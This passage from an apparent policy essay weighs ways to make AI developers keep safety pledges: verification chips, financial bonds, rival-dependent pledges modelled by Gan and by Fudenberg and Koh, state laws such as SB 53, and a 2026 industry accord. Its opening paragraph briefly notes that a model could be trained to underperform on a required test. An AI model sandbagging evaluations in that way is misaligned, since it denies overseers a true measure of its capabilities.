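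The chips would work best for the same kinds of pledges as a bond. They could measure how much computing power went into a model, but some definitions of "safe" may be too imprecise for a processor to check. They could require a model to take a test during training, but a developer might train the model to underperform on it, and no one yet knows how to prevent that.

The developer could also use other chips, or tamper with some during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices, among other precautions. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this check would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one device had been altered, the chance of catching it would be 0.1 percent, and one might be enough to steal a powerful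 model. The complete system doesn't exist yet, and early versions might have to compromise on security.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Even a perfectly credible pledge to slow down may achieve little if only one developer makes it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. If all three race, the risk is 75 percent. If one almost stops its research on new capabilities, the others slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57 percent. If a common rule holds all three to the same slow pace, the risk falls to 6 percent. In this model, restraint by one developer achieves about 27 percent of the reduction in risk that the common rule does.

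The 75 percent is an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and other assumptions would change the results. Still, credibility isn't enough in the model, because a bond that made one developer certain to keep its word would provide only about a quarter of the benefit. All three developers would need bonds, since each could still gain by speeding up while the others held back. Gan also notes that a common rule would raise questions under competition policy.

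Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when two rival firms would slow down without enforcement. In their model, the danger appears when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose both firms' profits grow 6 percent a year if they race and 3 percent if they keep to the pace of safety research, and both discount future profits at 10 percent a year. Keeping to the safe pace is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or about 14 times current annual profit. If racing brings a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, racing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06 + 0.01), or 20 times current annual profit. If the chance is 5 percent, racing is worth only about 11 times. In this example, the firms are better off holding back together once the yearly risk exceeds 3 percent.

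Each firm might still be tempted to race while the other held back. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves, without being forced to, when it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome can last. Bonds may help most at these levels, because each firm would hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same. When the risk is low, a bond would have to outweigh the whole gain from racing, and when it is high, the firms may not need one.

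In the model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A bond on the pace of development would therefore have to cover AI models that the developer uses only internally, and inspectors would need to check them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional treaty, cites a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for developers to pause together when an evaluation finds dangerous capabilities. Bonds could support such a scheme if each developer forfeited its deposit for continuing development after a rival's model failed an evaluation. But every failed evaluation would then be expensive for the whole industry, giving every developer a reason to prefer lenient evaluations.

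Starting with less demanding promises would be easier. *Who Can Say No?* recommends that a developer first disclose how it makes decisions, without revealing what its models can do or agreeing to slow down. This limits the disadvantage of going first, so more developers might accept it, although it would do less to reduce the danger.

### Legal duties instead of bonds

A law can penalize a breach even if the developer made no voluntary pledge and set no money aside. Three American states have passed laws on developers' safety frameworks, according to ARI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3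 million for later ones.

These fines are large enough to make a developer publish a report it has already written, but far too small to make it accept a delay that costs $1.6 billion, about 1,600 times California's maximum for one violation. A developer would accept the delay only if it expected a violation to bring other losses, such as lawsuits or departing customers.

The California law makes a developer's own framework binding, but lets the developer change it if they publish and justify any major change within 30 days. The law would seem to allow a revision like Anthropic's. ARI (2026) proposes that federal law set minimum standards for every framework and require independent checks on compliance. Developers could then weaken their promises, but not below those standards.

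On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no penalties. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarized one of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

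The accord is partly suited to being backed by a bond. Outsiders could easily tell whether a company had hired an auditor or appointed a committee, but it would be much harder to tell whether either was any good, because the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to set standards.

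The accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, if every developer raised the share of computing power it devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Developers would offset part of the benefit by racing faster. Gan therefore expects the accord's audits to reduce the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

Voluntary promises may have some legal force even without a bond. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) disputes the assumption that nothing enforces them, and argues that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. If a court took a published pledge as evidence of how careful a developer should have been, breaking it could be expensive after an accident. But that risk would deter a breach only if the developer expected an accident and expected a victim to prove the cause.

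### The case against binding

#### Mistakes become harder to correct

Forcing a developer to keep a promise can be pointless or dangerous. The developer might promise to run a particular test and then discover that its model had seen the answers during training, or it might promise to publish results that turn out to explain how to make a weapon.

The contract could let the outside evaluator, but not the developer, replace a faulty test or accept a confidential report. It could also expire after six months, so that a bad rule wouldn't last long. But with such a short term, a developer could decline to renew just before the pledge becomes burdensome, much as Anthropic revised its policy before it required a pause. Early renewal would at least give others some warning, as with the proposed chips. A developer can't keep complete freedom to respond to events and also offer complete assurance,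 so the parties have to choose how much of each they want.

#### Developers may report less

A large penalty gives a developer a reason to hide problems. Suppose a developer with $3 billion at stake discovers that it accidentally skipped a required test. If it reports the mistake, it loses the full amount. If it stays quiet, outsiders have a 30 percent chance of finding out, so its expected loss is only $900 million.

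*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbor rules, which reduce or waive penalties for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. If the developer would forfeit only $500 million by confessing, it would do better to confess. But if every confession earned a discount, the developer could profit from a deliberate breach by releasing its model early, gaining $1.6 billion, then confessing and paying $500 million. The requirement to correct the violation helps prevent this if it means withdrawing the model until the test is complete, because the developer would then give up most of its gain. The rules also exclude bad faith and some serious violations.

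Attaching the bond to disclosure instead of to the result would also help. The developer would then forfeit its bond only if it failed to run the test and publish the outcome, so it wouldn't lose the money for finding danger. This doesn't solve the problem Karnofsky described with promises to pause.

#### Rich companies can afford bonds more easily

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention in AI would mainly protect established companies. A fixed bond of $3.25 billion would do so, because a start-up with $100 million in revenue couldn't post it.

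Setting the bond at 5 percent of revenue would reduce the start-up's deposit to $5 million. But if the start-up had to borrow at 20 percent a year while the large developer gave up a return of only 5 percent, the bond would cost the start-up 1 percent of its revenue each year and the large developer 0.25 percent. A surety or an industry fund could narrow the gap by backing small developers that passed a careful inspection.

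Scaling the bond to revenue also makes sense only if a small company has less to gain from breaking its promise. A start-up selling a minor product may have less to gain, but one with a breakthrough model might multiply its revenue by releasing it a few months early. A $5 million bond wouldn't deter it, and its model could do as much harm as a large company's. Regulators could instead base the bond on what the model can do and exempt developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. This would spare most start-ups, but any start-up with a dangerous model would still need a backer willing to risk far more than the start-up could repay.
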